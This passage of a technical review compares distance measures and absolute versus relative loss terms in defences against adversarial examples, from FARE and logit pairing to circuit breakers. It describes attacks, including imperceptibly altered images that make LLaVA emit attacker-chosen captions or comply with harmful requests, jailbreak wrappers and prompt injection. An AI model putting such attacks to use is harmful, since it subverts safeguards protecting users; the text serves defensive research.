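# Relative and absolute loss terms in representation-based defences against adversarial examples

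## What these defences compare, and what "relative" means

Representation-based defences are training methods that make neural networks harder to fool. A network turns its input into a series of internal vectors, layer by layer, and these methods add a term to the training loss that acts on one or more of them. Most of the methods for images keep the vector roughly where it was when someone tampers with the input. Several of the methods for language models instead move the vectors for harmful text away from their old positions, so that the model can no longer continue such text usefully. Both approaches require a measure of how far apart two vectors are. Researchers disagree about how to measure this distance, and about whether it means much unless it is compared with another distance.

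### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model make a mistake or produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) shows one for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA first captioned a street photograph "A busy city street filled with people and traffic". After the researchers changed the photograph too slightly for a person to notice, LLaVA produced a caption directing readers to a web address the researchers had chosen.

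No pixel value in that photograph changed by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This limit is called the perturbation budget and written ε, so here ε is 4/255. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define x′ as an adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε. They concede that real attackers need not keep to small changes, but argue that a model that fails under this restriction will almost certainly fail without it. Attacks on language models rarely have such a budget. The attacker may append a string of tokens, rewrite the whole prompt, or tamper directly with the vectors that encode the words (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*).

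For images the standard search follows the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a version with a single step, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one projects the image back inside the budget:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_\epsilon\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)$$

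Here y is the correct label, η the step size, and $P_\epsilon$ the projection.

Adversarial training runs this search inside the training loop. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats it as two nested searches. The inner search looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer search looks for weights that make the loss under that perturbation small.

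$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x_i', y_i; \theta)$$

In practice the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, updates the weights on the resulting images, and repeats. Most of the image defences in this literature keep this loop and change L or add terms to it.

Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, depends on the attack as much as on the model. A defence can make gradients uninformative, so that PGD misses adversarial examples that still exist. Carlini and others have used this effect, called gradient masking, to explain why many published defences were later broken. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two variants of PGD that choose their own step size,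 the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They propose it as a minimal test for new defences.

One failure that Croce and Hein found has a bearing on representation losses. If a network multiplies all its class scores by a large constant, every decision stays the same, but the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can shrink to exactly zero in computer arithmetic. A published classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, had this problem, and PGD was ineffective against it until they scaled the scores back down. With a linear final layer, longer representations mean larger scores. So a training loss that leaves the length of a representation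 free could, at least in principle, also distort a weak evaluation. (One of the PGD variants in AutoAttack uses a loss that does not change under rescaling, for this reason.)

### Why supervise the representation at all

In an image classifier, the representation usually means the activations of the penultimate layer. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) follows this convention, under which a linear classifier maps the representation to the prediction. In CLIP, which maps images and texts into a shared space, the representation is the image encoder's output vector. Language models have a vector for each token at each layer, and the defender chooses which layers to use.

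Ordinary adversarial training already shapes these vectors indirectly, since the output depends on them. One reason to act on them directly is that attacks visibly shift them. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked images with PGD and plotted the penultimate-layer vectors in two dimensions. In an undefended network, attacked trucks that the network classified as birds landed in the middle of the cluster of real birds. Adversarial training moved some of them out of the cluster, but most were still inside. Such plots distort distances, so they are more useful for illustrating the problem than for measuring it.

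There is also a mathematical reason. Suppose f is an encoder and h is the loss of whatever system sits behind it, and suppose h changes by at most K for each unit that the representation moves. Then

$$h(f(x')) \le h(f(x)) + K\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2$$

and a defender who keeps the displacement small also keeps the damage small, without knowing what the system behind the encoder is for. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) makes an argument of this type. It suits CLIP well, because LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and other models all plug in the same frozen CLIP encoder. Someone who hardens that encoder once can swap it into all of them without retraining anything, and needs no labels to do it.

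The bound has two weaknesses. First, K may be very large when a whole language model follows the encoder. Second, the bound ignores direction, although a short move towards the wrong class can change a classifier's decision when a much longer move in another direction might not. This second weakness is much of the reason for comparing distances instead of just shrinking one.

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports empirical evidence that a penalty on representations can ease the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness better than a penalty on logits, the raw class scores. Simko and colleagues give another reason to use representations in language models. The same harmful content can appear in many formats, and they expect its internal representation to vary less than its wording.

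### Length and angle

The Euclidean distance between vectors a and b is the length of the straight line between them, $\|a-b\|_2$. Cosine distance is $1 - \cos(a,b)$, where

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

is the cosine of the angle between them. Take a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 8). They point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, but their Euclidean distance is 5. Now take a = (3, 4) and c = (4, 3), which have equal length. The cosine is 24/25, the cosine distance 0.04, and the Euclidean distance about 1.41.

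For vectors of length 1 the two measures carry the same information. Expanding the square gives

$$\|u-v\|_2^2 = \|u\|_2^2 + \|v\|_2^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

so the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. A paper that normalises its vectors and then penalises squared Euclidean distance is therefore using a cosine loss, whatever it calls it. For vectors of any length the same expansion, rearranged, separates the two ingredients:

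$$\|a-b\|_2^2 = \left(\|a\|_2-\|b\|_2\right)^2 + 2\,\|a\|_2\|b\|_2\left(1-\cos(a,b)\right)$$

The first part is the difference between the vectors' lengths, and the second is the difference in their direction, weighted by their lengths. Euclidean losses penalise both parts, whereas cosine losses penalise only the difference in direction, without weighting it by length.

Cosine distance is not strictly a metric. *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2022) lists four conditions for a metric: it is never negative, it is zero only between identical points, it is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance breaks the triangle inequality, since it is 1 between directions 90 degrees apart, but two steps of 45 degrees add up to only about 0.59. This hardly matters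 for training, because gradient descent does not need the triangle inequality. Cosine distance also breaks the second condition, which can matter, because a network can stretch or shrink a vector without changing the cosine distance. This is harmless if the next component uses only angles, as CLIP's own image classification does, but LLaVA also uses the vector's length, as Schlarmann and colleagues point out.

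### Alone, or against another distance

A defence can compare representations by length or by angle. How the loss uses that measurement is a separate choice, and discussions of these defences often treat the two choices as one.

An absolute term looks at one distance at a time. It may shrink the distance towards zero, increase it, or act only until the distance crosses a fixed threshold. *LORE*, a recent method for visual encoders, is of the threshold kind in spirit: it constrains embeddings to stay near a reference while the encoder learns to resist attacks. A relative term depends on how one distance compares with another. The standard case is the triplet loss,

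$$\max\left(0,\; d(\text{anchor},\text{positive}) - d(\text{anchor},\text{negative}) + m\right)$$

where the positive is an example that the anchor should be near, the negative is one that it should be far from, and m is the margin.

Suppose the anchor lies 0.3 from the positive and the margin is 0.5. If the negative is 0.9 from the anchor, the triplet loss is zero and training does not move the three points. If the negative is only 0.4 away, the loss is 0.4. An absolute penalty on the anchor-positive distance would be 0.3 in both cases, so it would keep pulling the positive and anchor together when the negative is already far enough away, and would pull no harder when the negative is too close.

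The cut-off at zero, more than the subtraction, makes this loss relative. Without it, the formula is the sum of two absolute terms, one that pulls and one that pushes, and the gradient of each distance does not depend on the size of the other. With the cut-off, both the pull and the push stop once the gap between the distances reaches m. A threshold on a single distance does not make a loss relative.

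The main methods sit as follows. FARE is the fine-tuning scheme of Schlarmann and colleagues; Sim-CLIP comes from Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*.

| Method | Source | Ruler | How the loss judges the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | Schlarmann and colleagues | Length (squared Euclidean) | Alone |
| Sim-CLIP | Hossain and Imteaj | Angle (negative cosine similarity) | Alone |
| Triplet adversarial training | Mao and colleagues | Angle (one minus the absolute value of the cosine) | Compared with the distance to a wrong-class image |
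| Language-model triplet defence | Simko and colleagues | Mixed (Euclidean plus cosine) | Compared with a second distance |

FARE and triplet adversarial training differ in both how they measure distance and what they compare. If one outperforms the other, we can't tell from that result which difference is responsible.

"Relative" is used in two senses. Simko and colleagues write that their method uses "relative rather than absolute distances", meaning that it compares two distances. Some authors instead call a cosine loss "relative" because it ignores the overall size of the vectors. "Scale-free" is a better name for that property. Sim-CLIP's loss is scale-free but absolute, because it shrinks a single angle. A triplet loss on Euclidean distances would be relative but not scale-free, because doubling every vector doubles the difference between the two distances while the margin stays fixed.

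Two other uses of the word differ from these. "Relative L2 error" is a Euclidean distance divided by the length of a reference vector. *Accurate Density of States Estimation* (2026), a study from another field, shows how this differs from cosine error. For a vector and its double, the relative L2 error is 1 when the original is the reference, while the cosine error is 0. "Relational" losses compare similarities, but they aim to match them rather than enforce a margin. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) computes the cosine similarity between every two clean examples in a group, does the same for their attacked versions, and penalises the difference between the two sets of similarities. This is a relative term by the definition above, but it has no positive or negative and does not require the right class to be nearer than the wrong one.

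### Pairs of inputs and pairs of models

A distance needs two endpoints, and the image and language-model literatures mostly choose different ones.

Image defences pair a clean input with an attacked one. Sim-CLIP passes both versions of an image through the same weights. Triplet adversarial training also uses a single network, but its anchor is the attacked image and its positive is a different clean image of the same class. FARE measures the distance from the attacked image in the new encoder to the clean image in the original, frozen encoder, so both the input and the model differ. Comparing FARE with Sim-CLIP in the table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure, because the two methods also differ in whether they use the original encoder as a reference.

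Most language-model defences compare two models' representations of the same text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) feeds each text to both the model in training and a frozen copy of the original model. The loss keeps their representations close on benign text and pushes them apart on harmful text. The triplet defence of Simko and colleagues keeps this setup and adds a third point, the average of the representations that the model in training gives to harmful text.

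The difference depends on whether the input has a harmless version. A tampered photograph of a street has a clean original, whose representation shows where the tampered one's should be. A request for help with a crime often has no harmless version, so the defender trains the model to move its representation of the request away from the old model's.

A jailbreak sometimes does have a twin, because it is often a plain request wrapped in extra text. If the model already refuses the plain request, its activations on that request can serve as the target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses Activation Consistency Training, which applies a Euclidean (L2) loss to the activations for the clean and the wrapped prompt. Since the two prompts differ in length, the loss covers only the longest ending they share; early trials that trained on all token positions went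 wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the loss as a mean squared error between activations, with the clean ones held fixed. In the table's terms, this is length, judged alone, with an input pair, so the method is closer to FARE than to circuit breakers. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) extends the method to prompt injection, where the hostile instructions are in a web page or email that the model reads.

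The choice of endpoints also changes what a triplet loss means. In Mao and colleagues' loss, the negative is an image from a different class, and the margin keeps the representation of an attacked truck away from those of birds. In Simko and colleagues' loss for harmful text, the negative is the original model's representation of the same text, and the margin sets how far fine-tuning must move that representation. The formula is the same in both, but evidence that it helps image classifiers is only weak evidence that it will help a language model refuse harmful requests.

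## Penalising the distance itself: logit pairing and embedding matching

The simplest absolute term penalises the distance an attack moves the representation. The argument for it is that, by the bound from the previous section, the output moves little if the representation moves little and the layers above it are smooth. But even a small change in the output can change the classifier's decision, so the argument also requires the movement to be small compared with the distance to the decision boundary.

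For a linear final layer the premise has an exact form. Let z be the representation of a clean image, and let class k receive the score $w_k \cdot z + b_k$. The distance from z to the boundary between the correct class y and another class k is

$$r_k(z) = \frac{(w_y - w_k)\cdot z + b_y - b_k}{\|w_y - w_k\|_2}$$

and no displacement shorter than the smallest $r_k$ can change the decision. An absolute term reduces the displacement, but $r_k$ does not appear in it. Suppose a network halves all its representations and doubles the weights of its final layer. The displacement under attack halves, so the penalty falls, but every $r_k$ halves too, and the network makes exactly the same mistakes as before. Something else in the training therefore has to keep the boundaries at a distance. In adversarial logit pairing, the classification loss does this. In FARE, a frozen copy of the original encoder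 does.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, put an absolute term on the logits, the raw class scores. They started from a gap in ordinary adversarial training. The model learns to label an attacked photograph of a cat "cat", but nothing in the loss connects the attacked photograph with the particular photograph it came from. They added that connection:

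$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here J is the adversarial training loss on a batch of m clean images and their attacked versions, f gives the logits, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the attacked version of $x_i$, L is an L2 loss and λ sets the weight of the pairing term. J covered equal numbers of clean and attacked images, whereas standard adversarial training uses only attacked ones. Kannan et al. expected the pairing term to guide the model towards better internal representations, and suggested pairing intermediate features as a next step.

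Their main result was on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a budget of 16/255. The model classified 3.9% of attacked images correctly with adversarial training alone and 27.9% with adversarial logit pairing. Gains were modest on smaller datasets, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN (photographed house numbers). The ImageNet attacks were all targeted, meaning the attacker aims for a particular wrong class, and none took more than ten steps.

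Kannan and colleagues also tried two low-compute variants that need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. They had included it only as an ablation and were surprised that it worked. Logit squeezing penalises the length of the logit vector. With random noise added to the training images, it reached 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD, not far below adversarial training.

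In hindsight, that success should have cast doubt on the attack. Pulling the logits of a 3 towards those of an 8 does not obviously limit how far an attack can move either, and if anything it brings both closer to the boundary between them.

### Stronger attacks on the same models

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan's group had released. Using the group's own evaluation code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 cut accuracy substantially. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps. At 16/255, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly under targeted attack, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Under untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, accuracy was 0.1%.

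Their plots of the loss around individual test images suggest why the shorter attacks had failed. Near the image, the loss was sometimes lower than in an undefended network, and its surface was "bumpier". PGD could still reach a high loss, but it needed more steps.

The 0.6% result does not strictly refute the published 27.9%. Kannan's group told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. Training for the released model also applied the classification loss only to clean images and used attacked images only in the pairing term, whereas the published method applied the classification loss to both.

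Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, filled this gap by training the variants themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They attacked the models with PGD, searching over the step size and number of steps and restarting from many random points within the perturbation budget. The two variants that take less compute, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, lost most of their accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy with clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% under the default attack to 4.1% under the strongest one, which used 10,000 restarts per image, and accuracy with logit squeezing fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% with clean logit pairing and 1.7% with logit squeezing.

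This is a fairly pure case of gradient masking. The two penalties had given the loss surface many local maxima, so PGD from a single starting point usually stopped at one that was not an adversarial example. For some digits, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to an adversarial example. A common check for gradient masking is to run an attack that needs only the model's outputs. That check would not have been enough here, because one such attack, SPSA, run without restarts, still left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST.

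Adversarial logit pairing was more robust, although the accuracy of a version that Kannan's group had released for Tiny ImageNet dropped from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without the pairing term, and these show most clearly how much it adds to adversarial training. The table gives the models' robust accuracy under the strongest attack Mosbach and colleagues used.

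| Dataset | Attacked share of training images | Adversarial training alone | With logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | All | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | 16.3% | 16.5% |

When half the training images were clean, the pairing term helped on all three datasets, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. When all of them were attacked, it made no useful difference. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so gaps of a point or so could be due to chance. The pairing term may mostly make up for the weaker adversarial signal in a half-clean batch. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 41.2% to 37.0% in the last row of the table. Mosbach's group leave open whether the remaining gains are real robustness or milder distortion of the same kind.

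### Why a small penalty can leave a large worst case

Write D(x) for the largest displacement that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

$$D(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2$$

A defender wants D(x) to be small, but training computes only the displacement at $\tilde{x}$, the point where a short search stopped. This displacement is at most D(x). Gradient descent then lowers it by whatever change to the weights is easiest. The same drop in training loss can come from flattening the network over the whole budget, which lowers D(x), or from reshaping the surface so that the search stops somewhere harmless, which leaves D(x) unchanged.

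Generating new attacks at every update helps, because a trick that defeats old adversarial examples may not defeat new ones. It is not a complete remedy if the search always uses the same small number of steps and the same step size. Evaluation has the same weakness, because any attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation. Mosbach and colleagues point out that this bound can be arbitrarily loose. Certified methods give lower bounds, but in 2018 they did not scale to ImageNet.

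Adversarial logit pairing also had a mismatch between its training attack and its pairing term. The attack searched for an image that the network would assign to a particular wrong class, and the pairing term then penalised the logit distance at that image, which may not have been the image with the largest logit distance. A defence meant to limit this distance can avoid the mismatch by having the attack maximise the distance directly.

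### FARE: matching a frozen encoder

FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues use to harden CLIP's image encoder, does exactly this. With $\phi_{\text{org}}$ for the original encoder, whose weights stay frozen, and φ for the copy in training, its loss for an image x is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the z whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of the clean image, and the weight update then reduces that distance. The method uses no classification loss or labels.

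Without a classification loss, the frozen encoder is essential. If the loss compared φ(z) with φ(x) and nothing else, an encoder that mapped every image to the same vector would score a perfect zero. The frozen target rules this out, and it also blocks the trick of halving every representation, because the target keeps its length. Since the clean image itself lies within the budget, the loss also limits how far the new encoder drifts on clean images:

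$$\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2 \le \sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$$

By the triangle inequality, no perturbation within the budget can move the new encoder's embedding by more than $2\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$. A single term therefore keeps the encoder both robust and close to the original, if the loss gets small and PGD comes close to finding the true maximum.

FARE training takes two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP model. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the result on 13 datasets by zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class whose text description has the highest cosine similarity with the image. The original encoder averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack at 2/255. An encoder trained with FARE at 4/255 averaged 61.1% on clean images, 45.9% under attack at 2/255 and 32.4% at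 4/255.

These figures are more trustworthy than the early ones for logit pairing. The evaluation used the first two attacks in AutoAttack, both variants of PGD, with 100 steps each. The encoder resisted these attacks, which target the classification directly, although FARE trains it against an attack that maximises embedding distance. The group also attacked LLaVA with 10,000 steps per image, trying to make it produce each of six chosen captions on 25 images. At 4/255 the attack succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with the one trained at 4/255. They note that an attack of only 500 steps is much less successful, so a shorter test would have made the weaker models look safer than they are.

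Adversarial images with perturbations of up to 64/255 led LLaVA to comply with 36 of 40 harmful requests when it used the original encoder, and with 23 when it used FARE's. Schlarmann's group call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

### From a Euclidean shift to a change in cosine

FARE penalises length, but CLIP classifies by angle. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small Euclidean shift also means a small change in cosine similarity with any text. Let a be the original embedding of an image, b the new one, and t the text embedding, scaled to length 1, which leaves the cosines unchanged. Then

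$$|\cos(a,t) - \cos(b,t)| = \left| t \cdot \left(\frac{a}{\|a\|} - \frac{b}{\|b\|}\right)\right| \le \left\|\frac{a}{\|a\|} - \frac{b}{\|b\|}\right\|$$

because the dot product of a unit vector with another vector never exceeds the other vector's length. Adding and subtracting $b/\|a\|$ splits the difference into two parts:

$$\frac{a}{\|a\|} - \frac{b}{\|b\|} = \frac{a-b}{\|a\|} + b\left(\frac{1}{\|a\|} - \frac{1}{\|b\|}\right)$$

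The first part has length $\|a-b\|/\|a\|$. The second has length $\big|\|b\|-\|a\|\big|/\|a\|$, which is no larger, because the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between the vectors. Together they come to at most $2\|a-b\|/\|a\|$. Exchanging a and b gives the same bound with $\|b\|$ underneath, and the smaller of the two applies:

$$|\cos(a,t) - \cos(b,t)| \le \frac{2\,\|a-b\|}{\max(\|a\|, \|b\|)}$$

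If an original embedding has length 10 and the shift has length 1, its cosine with any text changes by at most 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. This bound is loose by about a factor of two, because a shift of 1 can turn a vector of length 10 by at most 5.7 degrees, which changes a cosine by no more than about 0.10.

The theorem compares one image's embeddings in two encoders, so as stated it applies to clean accuracy. But the proof doesn't depend on where a and b come from. If b is the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image, the same inequality applies to robustness, with the same premise missing. When every cosine can change by up to 0.2, the correct class may lose 0.2 while a rival gains 0.2, so the bound guarantees the decision only if the correct class was ahead by more than 0.4. FARE's loss has no term that would create such a lead, so FARE relies on whatever lead the original CLIP had.

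The implication also holds in only one direction, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. This is why Schlarmann et al. prefer a Euclidean loss for an encoder that has to work inside LLaVA. Sim-CLIP disputes that choice.

The exact formula seems to matter little among length-based losses. In an ablation on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced FARE's squared Euclidean distance with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Average zero-shot robust accuracy at 2/255 was 33.9% with L1 and 33.7% with the squared distance, a difference too small to favour L1. Both losses gave 21.9% at 4/255 and 48.6% on clean images. The ablation does not show whether a loss based on angle would do better, since both losses are based on length.

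The choice of vectors in the loss may matter more. CLIP's encoder produces a summary vector, the class token, and one vector for each image patch. FARE's loss uses only the class token, while LLaVA and similar models use the patch vectors. In early experiments, Schlarmann's group found that including all the vectors used more memory and computation without improving results. *VEAttack* (2025), which attacks encoders of this kind, gives some reason to revisit the question, because it argues that a perturbation aimed at the class token affects the patch vectors less than one aimed at them directly. If so, FARE's inner search does not target the perturbations that would harm LLaVA most, although the LLaVA results show that it still gains a good deal of protection.

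### Later changes to FARE's loss

The most direct correction concerns clean accuracy. FARE's loss limits the drift on clean images only once the loss itself is small, and early in training it is not. *LORE* reports that clean accuracy drops sharply in this phase, most of all at large budgets such as 8/255 and 10/255, and that some of the pretrained knowledge never comes back. Its remedy keeps FARE's adversarial term and adds a limit for each image:

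$$\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2} \le \sqrt{\rho}$$

A small auxiliary network sets this constraint's weight for each image, and training raises the weight where the drift exceeds the limit. The permitted drift grows with the length of the original embedding, but training cannot change that length, so the term is still absolute.

On ViT-B/32 trained at 4/255, the constraint raised average zero-shot accuracy on clean images from 44.7% to 50.2%, and robust accuracy at 2/255 from 30.1% to 35.0%. For models trained at 2/255, the robust gain was 2.9 points. *LORE* makes five weight updates on each batch but trains its FARE baseline for the same number of epochs, so some of the gain could come from extra optimisation rather than the constraint. A simpler version, with a fixed weight on the clean drift, gave a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

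The theorem above also gives a cosine bound for this constraint, $2\sqrt{\rho}$. At the usual setting of ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.63, which is far too large to guarantee any classification, so the case for the method is empirical, as it is for FARE. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses a similar pair of terms for models that control robots. One pulls the embedding of an image containing an adversarial patch towards the original clean embedding, and the other holds clean embeddings in place.

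*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the loss to CLIP's text encoder, limiting the number of changed characters instead of the size of pixel changes. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. A stronger inner search nearly doubled the gain, from 9.9 points when training on random character changes to 18.7 with a search that tried 50 positions and then 50 characters.

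Shrinking the distance is a mistake when a one-character change turns a word into a different word, because the loss then trains the encoder to ignore a real difference in meaning. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed such changes in training, CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell to 65.5%, from 74.7% with the original text encoder. Forbidding changes that create new English words prevented most of this drop. Small pixel perturbations rarely cause this problem, since they don't change what a photograph shows.

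*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) tests label-free adversarial fine-tuning on tokenizers, which convert an image into a sequence of discrete codes. Models built on the original tokenizers had no robustness to attacks on the whole system, and the fine-tuned tokenizers improved robustness on every dataset. There are stronger options than matching a frozen encoder. In a comparison of encoders inside multimodal models, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 40.9 for FARE's encoder at 4/255, and between 51.0 and 57.8 for three encoders from AdvXL, a family built by adversarial training. These encoders differ from FARE's in more than the loss, so the gap is weak evidence about distance penalties themselves.

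Two papers combine FARE's term with a loss that compares alternatives. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder with FARE's distance and another with cross-entropy over class descriptions, lets each learn from the other, and merges their weights. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a triplet loss to FARE's term within a single encoder. The attacked image is the anchor, its own caption is the positive, and the negative is the other caption in the batch that lies closest to it.

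Wang and colleagues also trained with each term separately, which gives one of the few direct comparisons between an absolute and a relative term on the same data. At 2/255, average zero-shot robust accuracy was 37.7% with the distance term (absolute) alone, 33.7% with the triplet term (relative) alone and 38.9% with both. For answering questions about images, the figures were 29.0%, 24.2% and 30.1%. The absolute term alone was four to five points better than the relative term alone, and adding the relative term to it gained about one more point.

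Even that point is hard to attribute, because the triplet term brings in captions, which FARE does not use, and the ablation has no variant that pulls each image towards its own caption without a negative. It is also puzzling that robust accuracy fell to 0.2% when Wang's group chose the least similar caption as the negative. They explain that such easy negatives satisfy the triplet loss almost at once, so training stalls. But with the triplet loss at zero, the distance term should still have trained the model, and that term alone had reached 37.7%.

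## Measuring angle instead of length: cosine-similarity losses

FARE's Euclidean loss penalises changes in both the length and the direction of an embedding. CLIP ignores length when it classifies, so the penalty on length seems unnecessary for that purpose. Sim-CLIP, the method of Hossain and Imteaj, replaces the Euclidean distance with a cosine loss. They report better robustness than FARE on nearly every test, but these results probably come from a weak attack, and several of the arguments for the switch fail.

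### The gradient of cosine similarity

Write $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ for the vectors a and b scaled to length 1, and θ for the angle between them. A small step along a leaves its direction unchanged, while a small sideways step of length s turns it by about $s/\|a\|$. The gradient with respect to a therefore contains only the part of $\hat b$ that is perpendicular to a, divided by the length of a:

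$$\nabla_a \cos(a,b) = \frac{\hat b - \cos(a,b)\,\hat a}{\|a\|_2}, \qquad \|\nabla_a \cos(a,b)\|_2 = \frac{\sin\theta}{\|a\|_2}$$

In the earlier example, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the sine of the angle between the vectors is 0.28, so the gradient of the cosine with respect to a has length 0.28/5 = 0.056. Doubling a to (6, 8) halves this length to 0.028, although the cosine stays the same. The gradient of the squared Euclidean distance, 2(a − b), instead grows in length from 2.8 to 10.8.

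The sine is zero when the vectors are parallel, which is harmless because there is nothing left to correct. It is also zero when they point in opposite directions, where the loss is highest. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024) tests whether long embeddings and opposite embeddings slow self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. Long embeddings did, but opposite embeddings made a negligible difference. Opposite embeddings probably matter little in a defence too, because attacks seldom turn an embedding that far. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, the visual features of attacked images in an undefended LLaVA had an average cosine of 0.53 with the clean features, an angle of about 58 degrees. Adding noise to the images raised the cosine to 0.71.

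Training on cosine similarity also tends to lengthen embeddings. A step of size γ along the gradient is at right angles to a, so by Pythagoras

$$\|a'\|_2^2 = \|a\|_2^2 + \frac{\gamma^2 \sin^2\theta}{\|a\|_2^2}$$

and the new vector is never shorter than the old one. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) proves this for cosine similarity and for InfoNCE. The result is a trap of sorts, because cosine losses learn fastest on short embeddings and make them longer. L2 regularisation, which shrinks embeddings over time, counteracts the growth.

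These results assume that gradient descent moves the embedding directly, but in practice it changes only the network's weights. Suppose we double a network's last weight matrix, which doubles its embeddings. The gradient for that matrix halves, but the gradients for all earlier layers stay the same, because a change there now moves the embedding twice as far. The attacker's gradient is also unchanged, because the cosine is still the same function of the pixels. Longer embeddings therefore don't by themselves cause the failure that Croce and Hein found in a classifier with oversized scores.

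The loss does not constrain the length, and as Schlarmann and colleagues point out, training could change it by a different factor for each image.

### Do distances lose their meaning in high dimensions?

Hossain and Imteaj argue that CLIP embeddings have so many dimensions that the Euclidean distances between them become nearly uniform. A photograph might then be almost as far from its attacked version as from an unrelated photograph. They cite a 2001 paper by Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim on distance metrics in high-dimensional space in support.

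Under some conditions, distances between random points become relatively more uniform as the number of dimensions D grows. If the points' coordinates are drawn independently, the squared distance between two points is a sum of D independent terms. Its mean grows in proportion to D but its standard deviation only in proportion to √D, so its relative spread shrinks.

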